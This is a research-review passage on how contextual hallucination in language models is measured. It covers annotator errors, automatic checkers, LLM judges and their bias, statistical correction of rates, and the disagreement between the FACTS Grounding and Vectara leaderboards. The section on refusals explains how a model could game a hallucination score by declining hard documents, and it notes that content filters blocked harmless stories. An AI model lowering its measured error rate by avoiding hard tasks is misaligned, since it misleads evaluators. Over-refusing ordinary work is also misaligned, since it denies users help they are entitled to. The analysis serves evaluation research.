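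Of the 2,044 labelled sentences, 74% were faithful, 15% were fabricated or contradicted the document, and 9% were out-dependent. A strict definition of contextual hallucination includes out-dependent sentences, which raises the rate from 15% to 24%. Under 1% were ambiguous, meaning they had two readings with different verdicts, but people don't always agree on which sentences are ambiguous. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) reports agreement of about 0.73 on this, even with professional linguists as annotators.

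An omission adds no claim, so it is a contextual hallucination only if it changes a claim that remains. Bao and colleagues label a summary unwanted if it reports that the Earth was flat when the passage says only that people believed it was. Ding and colleagues likewise reject a summary that presents an anonymous source's report as fact. Changed emphasis can also count. When a reviewer complained that a restaurant was always crowded and a model wrote that it was "located in a crowded area", Niu and colleagues listed this as a subtle conflict. But a summary that accurately reports a drug's benefits and omits its side effects would pass all these checks.

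### Errors in the human labels

Trained annotators miss some hallucinations. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares RAGTruth's labels with a refined version that differs in 1,546 cases, including 676 where the original annotators had marked nothing. The most common additions were generalizations that went beyond the source, followed by errors of number or logic. FaithBench's labels have similar gaps. Every annotator accepted one summary that dated a Booker Prize shortlist to 2014, though the passage gives only the fact that it was the prize's 46th year.

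Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check two older sets of news summaries. Where both models disagreed with the human label, two adjudicators agreed with the models in 15 of 21 cases from one set and 55 of 63 from the other. These figures probably overstate how often the labels were wrong, because the adjudicators were two of the paper's authors and read the models' reasons before deciding, while the original annotators had given none.

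A more systematic problem affects labels for whole summaries. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that annotators instead pass summaries that are mostly right. They had five open-weight models judge every sentence in four benchmarks, then tested whether the label for the whole summary followed the worst sentence or the average across sentences. The label followed the average more closely with all five models on two benchmarks, and with three of the five on the other two. One of the benchmarks where all five models agreed is HaluEval, which is weak evidence about human annotators because Ding and colleagues list its annotator as ChatGPT.

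Whole-response labels probably miss some errors, particularly in long responses, and a manual check gives more direct evidence of this. Zhang and colleagues looked at summaries that were labelled faithful but contained a sentence that all five models had flagged. A reviewer confirmed that 61 of 78 flagged sentences were errors. Across the benchmarks, between 2% and 40% of the summaries labelled faithful had at least one sentence that all five flagged. Asking annotators to mark spans or judge each sentence makes it harder for them to rely on a general impression.

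### Entailment classifiers and question-based checks

The oldest automatic methods use models built for other tasks. An *entailment classifier* estimates the probability that one text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Developers train these classifiers mostly on pairs of short texts, so they work less well on whole documents. SummaC, a method from 2022, splits the source and the summary into sentences and scores every pair of source and summary sentences. In its simplest form, it averages the best scores for each summary sentence.

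This works if one source sentence contains all the support, but it can fail when the support is spread across several. For example, the summary "The bridge that opened in 1890 carries trains" needs both "The Forth Bridge carries trains" and "The Forth Bridge opened in 1890", since neither implies it alone. Averaging can also hide an unsupported sentence among a few supported ones. AlignScore, a later method, compares the response with longer chunks of the source.

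In question-based checks such as QAGS and FEQA, one model writes questions about the summary, for example "Who designed the bridge?", and another answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source. If the summary gives Brunel and the source gives Fowler and Baker, the mismatch points to an error. The method is well suited to finding wrong names and dates, but it can't catch a claim that no question covers, and it can't distinguish a mistake in answering from a mistake in the summary.

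### Splitting a response into claims

Claim-based methods break a response into small statements and check each one. For example, the sentence "The Forth Bridge, which Brunel designed, opened in 1890" contains a false claim about the designer and a true one about the date, which a single verdict on the whole sentence would not distinguish.

FActScore, from 2023, splits biographies into short factual statements and reports the share that an external source supports. It began as a measure of factuality, but the same procedure measures faithfulness if the context serves as the source. RefChecker writes each claim as a triple, such as (Forth Bridge, designer, Brunel). RAGAS has a language model list the statements in an answer and decide which of them the retrieved context supports, and the supported share is the faithfulness score. MiniCheck is a small model for the checking step. Its developers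 trained it on artificial errors produced by GPT-4 because they had too few human-labelled ones.

Splitting a response can hide an error. One FaithBench source passage mentions a song called "Hourglass" by the duo Disclosure and an album of the same name by James Taylor. GPT-4o wrote that the song was on Taylor's album. If the splitter listed the song and the album but not the supposed link between them, the check would miss the error.

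Bao and colleagues found signs that such methods overlook statements. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of bad responses a checker catches and the share of good ones it passes, so guessing scores 50%. RAGAS with GPT-4o scored 62.3% on FaithBench's whole summaries, the highest of any method. It scored 50.0% on single sentences, partly because any sentence it had not checked counted as passed. It may therefore have judged some summaries correctly for the wrong reason.

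### Trained detectors and prompted judges

A trained detector learns the whole task from labelled examples. Vectara's HHEM (Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model) takes a source and a summary and scores how consistent they are, without listing claims or giving reasons. The open version has only 110 million parameters, and its training data included part of RAGTruth. Since 2023, Vectara has used HHEM to rank models on a public leaderboard, which counts each summary as either consistent or hallucinated.

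Training on realistic errors matters a great deal. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on HaluEval, a dataset whose errors were inserted by a model on request. The detector reached an F1 of 99.6%, a score that combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are correct. On two datasets of naturally occurring errors, detectors trained the same way reached only 66% to 69%. Tests with planted errors therefore greatly overstate how well a detector will do in practice.

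A *prompted judge* is a general language model instructed to check a response against its source. In 2024, Niu and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo had an F1 score of 63.4% in this role, compared with 78.7% for Llama-2-13B, a much smaller model trained on RAGTruth. Chen and colleagues report that a plain prompted judge is now competitive with trained detectors.

The instructions given to a judge affect how well it performs. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had judges check each step of a model's reasoning about a supplied text. Gemma-4-31B's F1 was 77.5% when the prompt listed possible error types and 68.8% when it didn't. Longer instructions don't always help, however. When Bao and colleagues asked four OpenAI models to reason before giving a verdict, all four did worse than with a simple prompt.

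*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes FaithJudge, a method developed at Vectara that adds human labels to the judge's prompt. When the judge checks a new summary of an article, the prompt includes other models' summaries of the same article, the errors that annotators marked in them, the label they gave each error and the related parts of the article. Different models often make errors at the same places in a text, so the examples show the judge where to look. With more examples, the judge caught more errors but also wrongly flagged slightly more good summaries. FaithJudge only works on articles for which people have already labelled some summaries.

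### Agreement with human labels

Tamber and colleagues ran many of these checkers on four datasets. The table gives the balanced accuracy, in per cent, of each checker when given the whole summary at once.

| Checker | AggreFact | RAGTruth (summaries) | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore (large) | 72.7 | 52.8 | 57.4 | 50.3 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 |
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 |
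| GPT-4o, prompted | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 |
| o3-mini, prompted | 82.6 | 83.2 | 75.6 | 63.3 |
| FaithJudge with o3-mini | – | – | – | 84.0 |

The low scores on FaithBench should be read with caution because the dataset is harder for HHEM and GPT-4o than ordinary summaries would be. It uses passages on which existing detectors, including these two, disagreed. The evaluation also left out the benign and questionable summaries, and FaithJudge's balanced accuracy fell to 77.6% when those counted as errors.

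Checking claims one at a time did not reliably help. It raised HHEM's average over the four datasets from 65.8% to 67.1% and lowered MiniCheck's from 73.5% to 71.2%. Claim-based checking is useful because it shows a reader which statement is wrong, but these results don't suggest that it judges the whole response more accurately.

Newer judges do better. Ding and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 82.5% for GPT-5 and 60.8% for MiniCheck on their own set of sentences, after removing the unclear ones. DeepSeek-V3 scored about the same as MiniCheck but made a different kind of mistake. Nine in ten of the sentences it flagged were unfaithful, but it found only 21% of all the unfaithful sentences. LLM-Check, which looks for signs of error in a model's attention, scored 53.6%. GPT-5's score may be somewhat too high, because it was one of five models whose disagreements with the annotators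 led to labels being rechecked.

Pham and colleagues provide the most recent comparison. They tested judges on 437 chains of reasoning, chosen because three open-weight judges had disagreed about them. Human annotators agreed well on whether each step was faithful (0.82 after correcting for chance). Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an F1 of 81.5%, GPT-5.4 78.5% and Llama-3.1-8B 45.8%. The leading judges are now useful on hard cases but still make many mistakes, and a small judge can perform very poorly.

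### From verdicts to a rate

Once a checker has given its verdicts, there are two common ways to turn them into a rate.

claim-level rate = unsupported claims / all claims

response-level rate = responses with at least one unsupported claim / all responses

The claim-level and response-level error rates can differ widely. Suppose every response makes 20 claims, each claim has a 0.98 probability of being supported, and errors are independent. The claim-level rate is 2%. The probability that a response has no error is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, so the response-level rate is about 33%. The response-level rate would be about 10% with 5 claims per response and about 64% with 50.

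Errors are not independent. In 100 responses of 20 claims each, a claim-level rate of 2% means 40 errors. They could all be in two responses or spread over 40, so the response-level rate could be anywhere from 2% to 40%. RAGTruth's errors cluster. Its annotators marked 14,289 spans in 17,790 responses, and if those had fallen at random, about 55% of responses would have contained at least one, but only 43% did. This is partly because some models and tasks produce far more errors than others.

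Response-level hallucination rates favour models that write short responses. Niu and colleagues found more errors per response as responses got longer, so they also report marked spans per 100 words. A model can lower either rate by declining to answer or by copying the source. Vectara's leaderboard counts responses of five words or fewer as refusals, and Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a model that simply copied the article would avoid hallucinations altogether. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without the answer rate and some measure of length.

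### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

A judge makes two kinds of mistake, and they do not usually cancel out. Its *true-positive rate* is the share of bad responses that it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of good responses that it flags. If r is the true hallucination rate, the judge is expected to report

observed rate = r × true-positive rate + (1 − r) × false-positive rate

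Solving for r gives

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation.

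Suppose a judge flags 15% of responses, and its true-positive rate is 80% and its false-positive rate is 10%. The true rate of bad responses is then (0.15 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or about 7%, less than half the flagged rate. Out of 1,000 responses, about 71 are bad, and the judge catches 57 of them. It also flags 93 of the 929 good ones, so most of its flags are false alarms. FaithJudge had similar error rates on FaithBench, where it flagged 322 of 396 unwanted summaries (81%) and 27 of 203 consistent ones (13%).

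This judge overstates true rates below a third and understates those above it, so it shrinks the differences between models. If a new architecture cut the true rate from 10% to 5%, the measured rate would fall from 17% to 13.5%, a reduction of about a fifth instead of a half.

Researchers estimate the judge's error rates from a *calibration set* of responses that people have also labelled, and a small set leaves a lot of uncertainty. In the example, 100 bad and 100 good calibration responses would give a 95% interval from 0% to about 15%, even with an unlimited number of test responses. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, because most responses are good. Lee and colleagues therefore propose labelling a small pilot sample first, then choosing how many good and bad responses to add.

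The correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates for every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that sharing one calibration set between models can bias the comparison, and that the bias grows as the gap between the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates narrows. For example, suppose two models both have a true hallucination rate of 7%, but the judge wrongly flags 10% of one model's good responses and 13% of the other's. If the researcher uses 10% for both, the second model's corrected rate will be 11%, which is four points too high. With a weaker judge, whose true-positive rate is only 30 points above its false-positive rate, the error would be about nine points.

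Labelling a sample from each model avoids this problem. The problem matters less when two architectures were trained the same way and write similarly, though the assumption that they do is worth checking.

### Judging against a reference answer

Some evaluations give the judge a correct answer instead of the source. For example, GPT-4o judged the Differential Transformer's responses using reference answers. This method suits questions with one short answer, and the judge doesn't have to read a long document. It mainly measures whether the model got the answer right.

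A response can match the reference and still contain unsupported claims. In Pham and colleagues' test set, 49.5% of the reasoning chains with at least one unfaithful step reached the correct answer. A judge given only the final answer would have passed all of these chains. A model might also recall the answer from training without using the context, or give the right date and add an invented detail that the reference doesn't mention.

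Comparison with a reference can also penalize good responses, because a faithful answer can be worded differently or include other details from the source. To find likely hallucinations, Chen and colleagues chose questions on which one model's answer shared almost no wording with the reference. They then collected answers to those questions from three models, and only 35% of the samples were hallucinated. A language model comparing the two texts handles paraphrase better than a count of shared words does, but without the source it cannot check whether an extra detail is supported.

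Checking a response against its source misses some failures. A response can be faithful to the document but fail to answer the question, or report a minor point and leave out the main one. If the source is wrong, a faithful response will repeat the mistake. The source is still the right standard for contextual hallucination, and a reference answer is useful as a separate check on whether the response did the task.

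### Bias towards a judge's own models and towards length

A judge might be lenient with text from its own model family. Tamber and colleagues tested this by having three models judge their own and one another's responses on the same 511 items. The table shows how many responses each judge flagged.

| Model that wrote the responses | Judge: o3-mini | Judge: Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judge: Llama 4 Maverick |
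|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | 31 | 71 |
| o3-mini | 64 | 29 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 105 | 72 | 110 |

No judge ranked itself first. Gemini ranked o3-mini slightly ahead of itself, o3-mini ranked itself second, and Llama ranked itself last. The ranks could still hide a milder bias. Llama flagged only 16 more of its own responses than of o3-mini's, while the other two judges found differences of 41 and 43 between the same two models. Llama may be lenient towards its own responses, or it may just be a less accurate judge, which would shrink a real difference. Rates from different judges are not comparable, since o3-mini's count ranges from 29 to 94 depending on the judge.

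The usual remedy is to combine judges from different companies. FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google, used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges. In Tamber and colleagues' tests, using a majority vote of three judges instead of o3-mini alone raised balanced accuracy from 84.9% to 88.0% on RAGTruth's summaries, but lowered it from 85.4% to 83.8% on its question answering. The judges can also share a weakness, which a vote won't correct.

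Response length also affects judgements. Judges tend to favour the longer of two answers when choosing the better one, but checking faithfulness sentence by sentence puts long answers at a disadvantage. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of faithful sentences, independently of one another, would flag at least one sentence in 19% of fully faithful responses with four sentences and 64% of those with twenty. A judge that reads the whole response at once may instead overlook one unfaithful sentence in a long text, as human annotators seem to do.

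Researchers can reduce the effect by giving every model the same word limit, as Niu and colleagues did for news summaries, and by estimating the judge's error rates separately for short and long responses.

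## What current benchmarks report

Two public leaderboards, Google's FACTS Grounding and Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard, compare commercial models on contextual hallucination. Both give each model a document and use other models to check the response against it, but they rank some of the same models very differently. Both companies have an interest in the results, since Google ranks its own Gemini models and Vectara sells the detector that produces its scores.

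### FACTS Grounding

When Google DeepMind (2024) launched the first version of the benchmark, it warned that progress can quickly overtake a benchmark. A year later, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version with the same documents and requests but new judges. The set has 1,719 items. According to *Google's DeepMind Aims to Fix LLMs' Lying Ways*, Google published 860 and kept 859 private so that developers could not tune their models to the whole test.

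Each item has a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request that needs a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document. In one item, a user who has seen videos of window-washing robots asks how the robots work and what they mean for the people who do the job now. Another gives a legal analysis of medical marijuana prosecutions and asks what one appeals court concluded. The request writers avoided tasks that needed creativity, expert knowledge, mathematics or logical reasoning, so a wrong answer should mostly reflect how the model used the text.

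A response has to pass two checks. The first is grounding, which a response fails if even one claim that needs support lacks it. The second is whether the response answers the request. For example, if a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, the reply that the company "faced challenges" fails because it gives almost no information, even though the document supports it. The published score is the share of responses that pass both checks, averaged over two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. It does not separate ungrounded responses from unhelpful ones.

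### How often the FACTS judges are wrong

Cheng and colleagues tested candidate judges on 320 responses that people had already labelled. The counts below are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

| Judge | Benchmark version | Ungrounded responses caught (of 68) | Grounded responses wrongly flagged (of 252) | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 10 | 3 | 80.9% |
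| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 19 | 54 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 20 | 29 | 75.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 33 | 42 | 75.9% |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 46 | 69 | 71.6% |

Cheng and colleagues chose judges by their average F1 on grounded and ungrounded responses, because a judge can have high accuracy without catching any errors. A judge that called every response grounded would be correct 79% of the time, more often than either of the new judges. The new judges catch far more errors than the old ones did, but they also flag many grounded responses as ungrounded.

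On average, the two judges flag 58% of ungrounded responses and 22% of grounded ones. If they made mistakes at the same rates on the leaderboard, a model with no ungrounded responses would score about 78, and a model with only ungrounded responses would score about 42. The gap between two models' scores would be about a third of the true gap. These figures are rough because the validation set has only 68 ungrounded responses.

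OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2, which is below that supposed minimum. Either many of its responses failed to answer the request, or the judges flagged its writing more often than they flagged the responses in the validation set, but the published figures don't show which.

The judges could also favour models from their own companies. Cheng and colleagues used judges from both Google and OpenAI to reduce this bias, but the four highest-scoring models all come from those two companies. The bias can't fully explain the results, because OpenAI's o3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 scored between 36 and 50. However, the second version has no Claude judge, so any leniency towards Google's and OpenAI's models would disadvantage Anthropic's.

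### Grounding and closed-book scores

The same suite includes a closed-book test, in which models answer 2,104 short factual questions from what they learned in training. The table shows scores, with 95% intervals, for eight of the fifteen models that Cheng and colleagues evaluated in December 2025.

| Model | Grounding | Closed-book |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 ± 2.0 | 63.2 ± 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 ± 2.1 | 30.7 ± 2.0 |
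| GPT-5 | 69.6 ± 2.1 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 ± 2.1 | 76.4 ± 1.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 ± 3.3 | 30.6 ± 2.0 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 ± 2.3 | 58.6 ± 2.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 ± 2.3 | 43.2 ± 2.1 |
| o3 | 36.2 ± 2.2 | 57.1 ± 2.1 |

A model that is good at grounding is not necessarily good at closed-book questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash did almost twice as well as o3 on grounding but about half as well on closed-book questions. Across all fifteen models, the rank correlation between the two scores is only about 0.28, where 1 would mean the same order on both tests and 0 no relation. A model's scores on the two tests are not directly comparable, because the closed-book set contains only questions that five open-weight models had all got wrong.

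Newer models were not always more faithful. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on closed-book questions but 5 points lower on grounding. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points lower than GPT-5 on grounding. Because scores can change this much between consecutive models from one company, a model's leaderboard position is a poor guide to the quality of its architecture.

The intervals are about as wide as the number of items alone would make them, and they don't include the judges' errors. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash are therefore effectively tied, and even Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead is less certain than it looks. All of these models predate 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to the best systems now in use.

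### Vectara's leaderboard

The original version of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* used 1,000 short documents, mostly news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail. Vectara calculated hallucination rates on the 831 documents that every model had summarized. By August 2025, the test could barely separate the leading models. The top entry had a rate of 0.6%, compared with 1.4% for GPT-5 set to reason at length, a difference of about seven documents. Vectara's own model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, ranked fifth at 0.9%.

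Vectara rebuilt the test in November 2025 with over 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens. The articles, which Vectara keeps private, cover subjects including law, medicine, finance and sport. About half are simple, such as a personal essay on panic attacks, and the rest are harder, such as a technical manual's explanation of how pin voltages determine how a device starts up.

Models must summarize each article in no more than a fifth of its length. The instructions include "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." HHEM scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Articles that a model declines to summarize don't count towards its hallucination rate. Vectara reports the answer rate separately, and left models with answer rates below 95% out of its launch chart.

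At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b all had rates above 10%. Rates were higher on the harder articles and tended to rise with article length.

The rebuild changed some models' rates much more than others'. Flash-Lite had scored 2.9% on the old test, so its rate hardly changed, while gpt-oss-120b went from 2.4% to over 10%. Vectara changed the articles and the instructions at the same time, so it is hard to know which caused the increase. The longer and harder articles are the obvious possible cause, but the stricter instruction could also have affected some models more than others.

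Vectara has a commercial interest in these results. Its announcement ends by offering HHEM and a companion product that corrects hallucinations, and poor scores for well-known models help sell both. The results may still be accurate, but outsiders cannot fully check them because the articles are private and the leaderboard uses the commercial version of HHEM instead of the open one.

### Why the two leaderboards disagree

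Gemini 3 Pro was near the top of FACTS Grounding but was not in Vectara's top 25. GPT-5 also did well on FACTS Grounding and poorly on Vectara's test. At least four differences between the tests could explain why their results disagree.

A FACTS response must answer a particular question in enough detail to be useful, while a Vectara summary only has to be consistent with the article. A model that copies a few sentences from the source would do very well on Vectara's test but might fail the FACTS check that a response answers the request. Connecting facts from different parts of a document risks more errors, and Vectara's test never rewards it, though FACTS sometimes does.

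The tests may also differ in whether they allow inference. Suppose an article says that 40 patients began a trial and 10 dropped out, and a summary says that 30 finished. Vectara's instructions forbid this inference, though it is correct if nobody was removed for another reason. FACTS has no such general ban, so a judge could reasonably accept the sentence as grounded.

FACTS counts refusals as failures, but Vectara excludes them from its hallucination rate. Vectara uses HHEM, a trained detector, while FACTS prompts general models to judge responses.

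Vectara's other leaderboard suggests that the last difference matters. It uses FaithJudge, which gives a judge examples of errors that humans labelled in other responses to the same source. The table compares the old HHEM rates from August 2025 with the FaithJudge rates in the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025).

| Model | HHEM | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.0% | 11.9% |
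| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.0% | 16.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 7.7% | 9.8% |

DeepSeek-R1-0528 has the highest hallucination rate of the five according to HHEM and the lowest according to FaithJudge. The change of judge may not explain the whole reversal, because the FaithJudge leaderboard also covers question answering and writing from structured data. Still, the same company runs both leaderboards, and someone choosing between GPT-4.1 and R1-0528 would pick a different model depending on which leaderboard they used.

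### Whether reasoning makes models less faithful

In Vectara's launch results, most of the well-known models with hallucination rates above 10% were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. This has encouraged the view that reasoning models are less faithful to their sources, but the results compare models from different companies with different training. A better test compares closely related models, or one model at different settings, and the August 2025 table contains several such pairs.

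| Less reasoning → more reasoning | Hallucination rate | Average summary length (words) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 minimal → GPT-5 high | 4.9% → 1.4% | 84 → 96 |
| o4-mini low → o4-mini high | 6.8% → 5.1% | 82 → 79 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with thinking | 4.4% → 4.5% | 98 → 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3.9% → 14.3% | 88 → 77 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 → DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 8.0% → 7.7% | 79 → 139 |

Only the first DeepSeek pair supports the claim that reasoning increases errors, but it supports it strongly. With more reasoning, the number of documents in which GPT-5 made errors fell from about 41 to 12, while Claude's number changed by about one. DeepSeek's later reasoning model did no worse than the non-reasoning model released a few months before it.

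The first three pairs use the same model at different settings, but DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 differently. This suggests that something in how DeepSeek trained R1, rather than the extra thinking itself, explains its result. OpenAI's o3 is consistent with this, since it did worse than GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, on both leaderboards (6.8% against 2.0% on Vectara's old test, and 36.2 against 45.6 on FACTS). But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are also reasoning models, were among the best on FACTS.

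In *GRACE*, Pham and colleagues test the effect of training more directly. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They rewarded one version of each model only for correct final answers, and another also for reasoning steps that the supplied text supported. The table gives the average faithfulness of the reasoning steps, as judged by Qwen3.5-27B.

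| Model size | Before training | Reward for answers only | Reward for answers and faithful steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 67.7 | 63.6 | 74.6 |
| 4 billion | 77.3 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
| 8 billion | 78.3 | 76.1 | 79.1 |

Training that rewarded only correct answers made the smallest model much better at its tasks but less faithful. Its score on questions that combine several passages rose from 17.7 to 39.1, while its faithfulness fell by 4 points. Faithfulness fell less in the 8-billion-parameter model and did not fall in the 4-billion-parameter model. Scoring with a second judge, Gemma-4-31B, showed the same pattern. Training for correct answers can therefore modestly reduce faithfulness, at least in some small models.

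The improvement from rewarding faithful steps is harder to interpret because Pham and colleagues used Qwen and Gemma judges both to label the reward model's training data and to measure faithfulness. Some of the gain could come from learning what those judges score highly. Accuracy also rose with the added reward at every model size, which suggests that this doesn't explain the whole gain.

Summary length explains little of the difference in hallucination rates between models in Vectara's old results. R1 wrote shorter summaries than V3 and had almost four times its hallucination rate, while R1-0528 wrote much longer summaries than V3-0324 and had about the same rate. GPT-5's summaries got longer as its errors fell. The announcement of the new test does not give summary lengths for each model, so length could still affect hallucination rates there.

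Inference is a more promising explanation. A model that reasons about an article may include its conclusions in the summary. Some of these may be wrong, and a detector could flag even the right ones. Pham and colleagues count any valid deduction from the text as faithful and still found unfaithful steps in every dataset, so GRACE contains many wrong conclusions.

The types of error depended heavily on the task. On questions from law-school, business-school and civil-service exams, at least 98% of errors were failures of reasoning. About a third of those in the test set were conclusions stronger than the text allowed, such as a possibility treated as a certainty. On questions that required facts from several Wikipedia passages, at least 97% of errors came from mishandling the evidence. Almost half of those in the test set were claims that no passage supported. Others attached a fact to the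 wrong person, or said information was missing when it was there.

Between 29% and 31% of reasoning steps were unfaithful on the exam questions, and between 44% and 49% on the Wikipedia questions. Larger models had lower rates, with three open-weight models of 27 to 35 billion parameters averaging 24% and five models of 7 to 14 billion averaging 44%. Pham and colleagues chose responses on which automatic judges had disagreed, so these rates are not typical. GRACE can show how reasoning goes wrong, but not whether reasoning makes the final answer less faithful, because it doesn't test the same models without reasoning.

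Part of the apparent gap may come from the judge. DeepSeek-R1-0528's hallucination rate was almost four times GPT-4.1's under HHEM but slightly lower than GPT-4.1's under FaithJudge. The FaithJudge difference is about 11 responses out of 511 and could easily be chance, but the large disadvantage seen under HHEM does not appear. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can also reason before answering, had the two lowest rates on the poster.

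The claim that reasoning models are generally less faithful is therefore too strong. DeepSeek-R1 and o3 did badly on these tests, and training that rewards only correct answers is a plausible reason. A convincing test would run each model with reasoning on and off over Vectara's new articles, then have people sort the flagged sentences into inventions, wrong inferences and correct inferences. Without this sorting, correct inferences from the article could be counted as unfaithful.

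### How refusing raises a score

A model can lower its hallucination rate by declining difficult requests. Suppose a test has 80 easy documents, on which a model hallucinates 5% of the time, and 20 hard ones, on which it hallucinates half the time. If the model answers everything, it makes 14 errors in 100 responses, a rate of 14%. If it declines the hard documents, it makes 4 errors in 80 responses, and its rate falls to 5% even though it is no better at reading the documents.

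Vectara's answer rate would show this by falling from 100% to 80%. FACTS would count the 20 refusals as failures, so the model's score would drop from 86 to 76, assuming perfect judges and that every answer was useful. The same change in behaviour would therefore move the model up Vectara's leaderboard and down the FACTS leaderboard.

Even a fairly high answer rate leaves a model's hallucination rate over all the articles uncertain. If a model summarizes 95% of the articles and hallucinates in 10% of those summaries, its rate over all of them could be anywhere from 9.5% to 14.5%, depending on how often it would have hallucinated on the ones it declined. This matters more on the new Vectara test than on the old one, because the old rates used a common set of documents that every model had summarized, while each new rate uses whichever articles that model chose to summarize.

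On the old test, some refusals came from companies' content filters rather than the models themselves. These filters blocked harmless news stories because they contained trigger words. Kimi-K2 answered only 89.5% of the documents and Qwen2.5-Max 88.8%. A low answer rate is worth investigating, but it doesn't prove that a model skipped difficult texts.

Cheng and colleagues' search benchmark shows the trade-off in real models. It gives each model a search tool and compares the model's answers with known correct answers. This measures correctness rather than faithfulness, but refusals affect both measures in the same way.

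| Model | Declined | Correct, of those attempted | Correct, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 22.2% | 89.7% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.4% | 87.6% | 83.8% |

Claude scores slightly higher than Gemini on the questions each model attempted, but much lower when all questions count. Claude gave wrong answers to about 8% of all the questions, compared with about 12% for Gemini. Someone checking drug doses might prefer Claude because it gave fewer wrong answers, while someone looking up film dates would probably prefer Gemini because it gave more correct ones.

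An answer rate counts a response as an answer even if it leaves out most of what the user needs. The FACTS check for answering the request catches the worst of these cases. A stricter check is recall, the share of the important facts that a response includes. The FACTS benchmark for questions about images measures recall against lists of essential facts that people wrote in advance. On that benchmark, GPT-5 mini had the highest share of responses without a contradiction, 65.1%, against 57.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. But Gemini 3 Pro covered the essential facts more often (68.4% against 58.8%) and also did both more often (46.1% against 41.5%).

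Declining is sometimes the right response. Vectara's instructions give models a sentence for declining when a text is unreadable or has too little content to summarize, and using that sentence is better than inventing a summary. Every FACTS request can be answered from its document, so the benchmark can safely count all refusals as failures, but it can't show whether a model refuses when it should. Measuring that requires a test that mixes answerable and unanswerable requests and reports errors on each separately.

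## Whether misplaced attention causes contextual hallucination

The case for changing a model's attention in order to reduce contextual hallucination rests on four premises:

1. When a model writes something unfaithful, it attends less to the context, or its attention is more scattered.
2. That attention pattern causes the error.
3. A different architecture can correct the pattern.
4. Correcting the pattern reduces the errors.

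Researchers can test the first two premises on existing models by measuring attention and interfering with it. The last two need models trained with a new architecture. "Differential Transformer" presents one such architecture and reports that it puts more attention on the relevant text. If the second premise is false, an architecture could do this without changing the hallucination rate.

### Lookback Lens

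Chuang and colleagues built the best-known test of the first premise. Their detector, Lookback Lens, uses only a model's attention weights and never sees the text. As a model writes, each head divides its attention between the context and the tokens the model has already written. For every head, the detector computes

lookback ratio = C / (C + N)

where C is the average weight on a context token and N is the average weight on a newly generated token.

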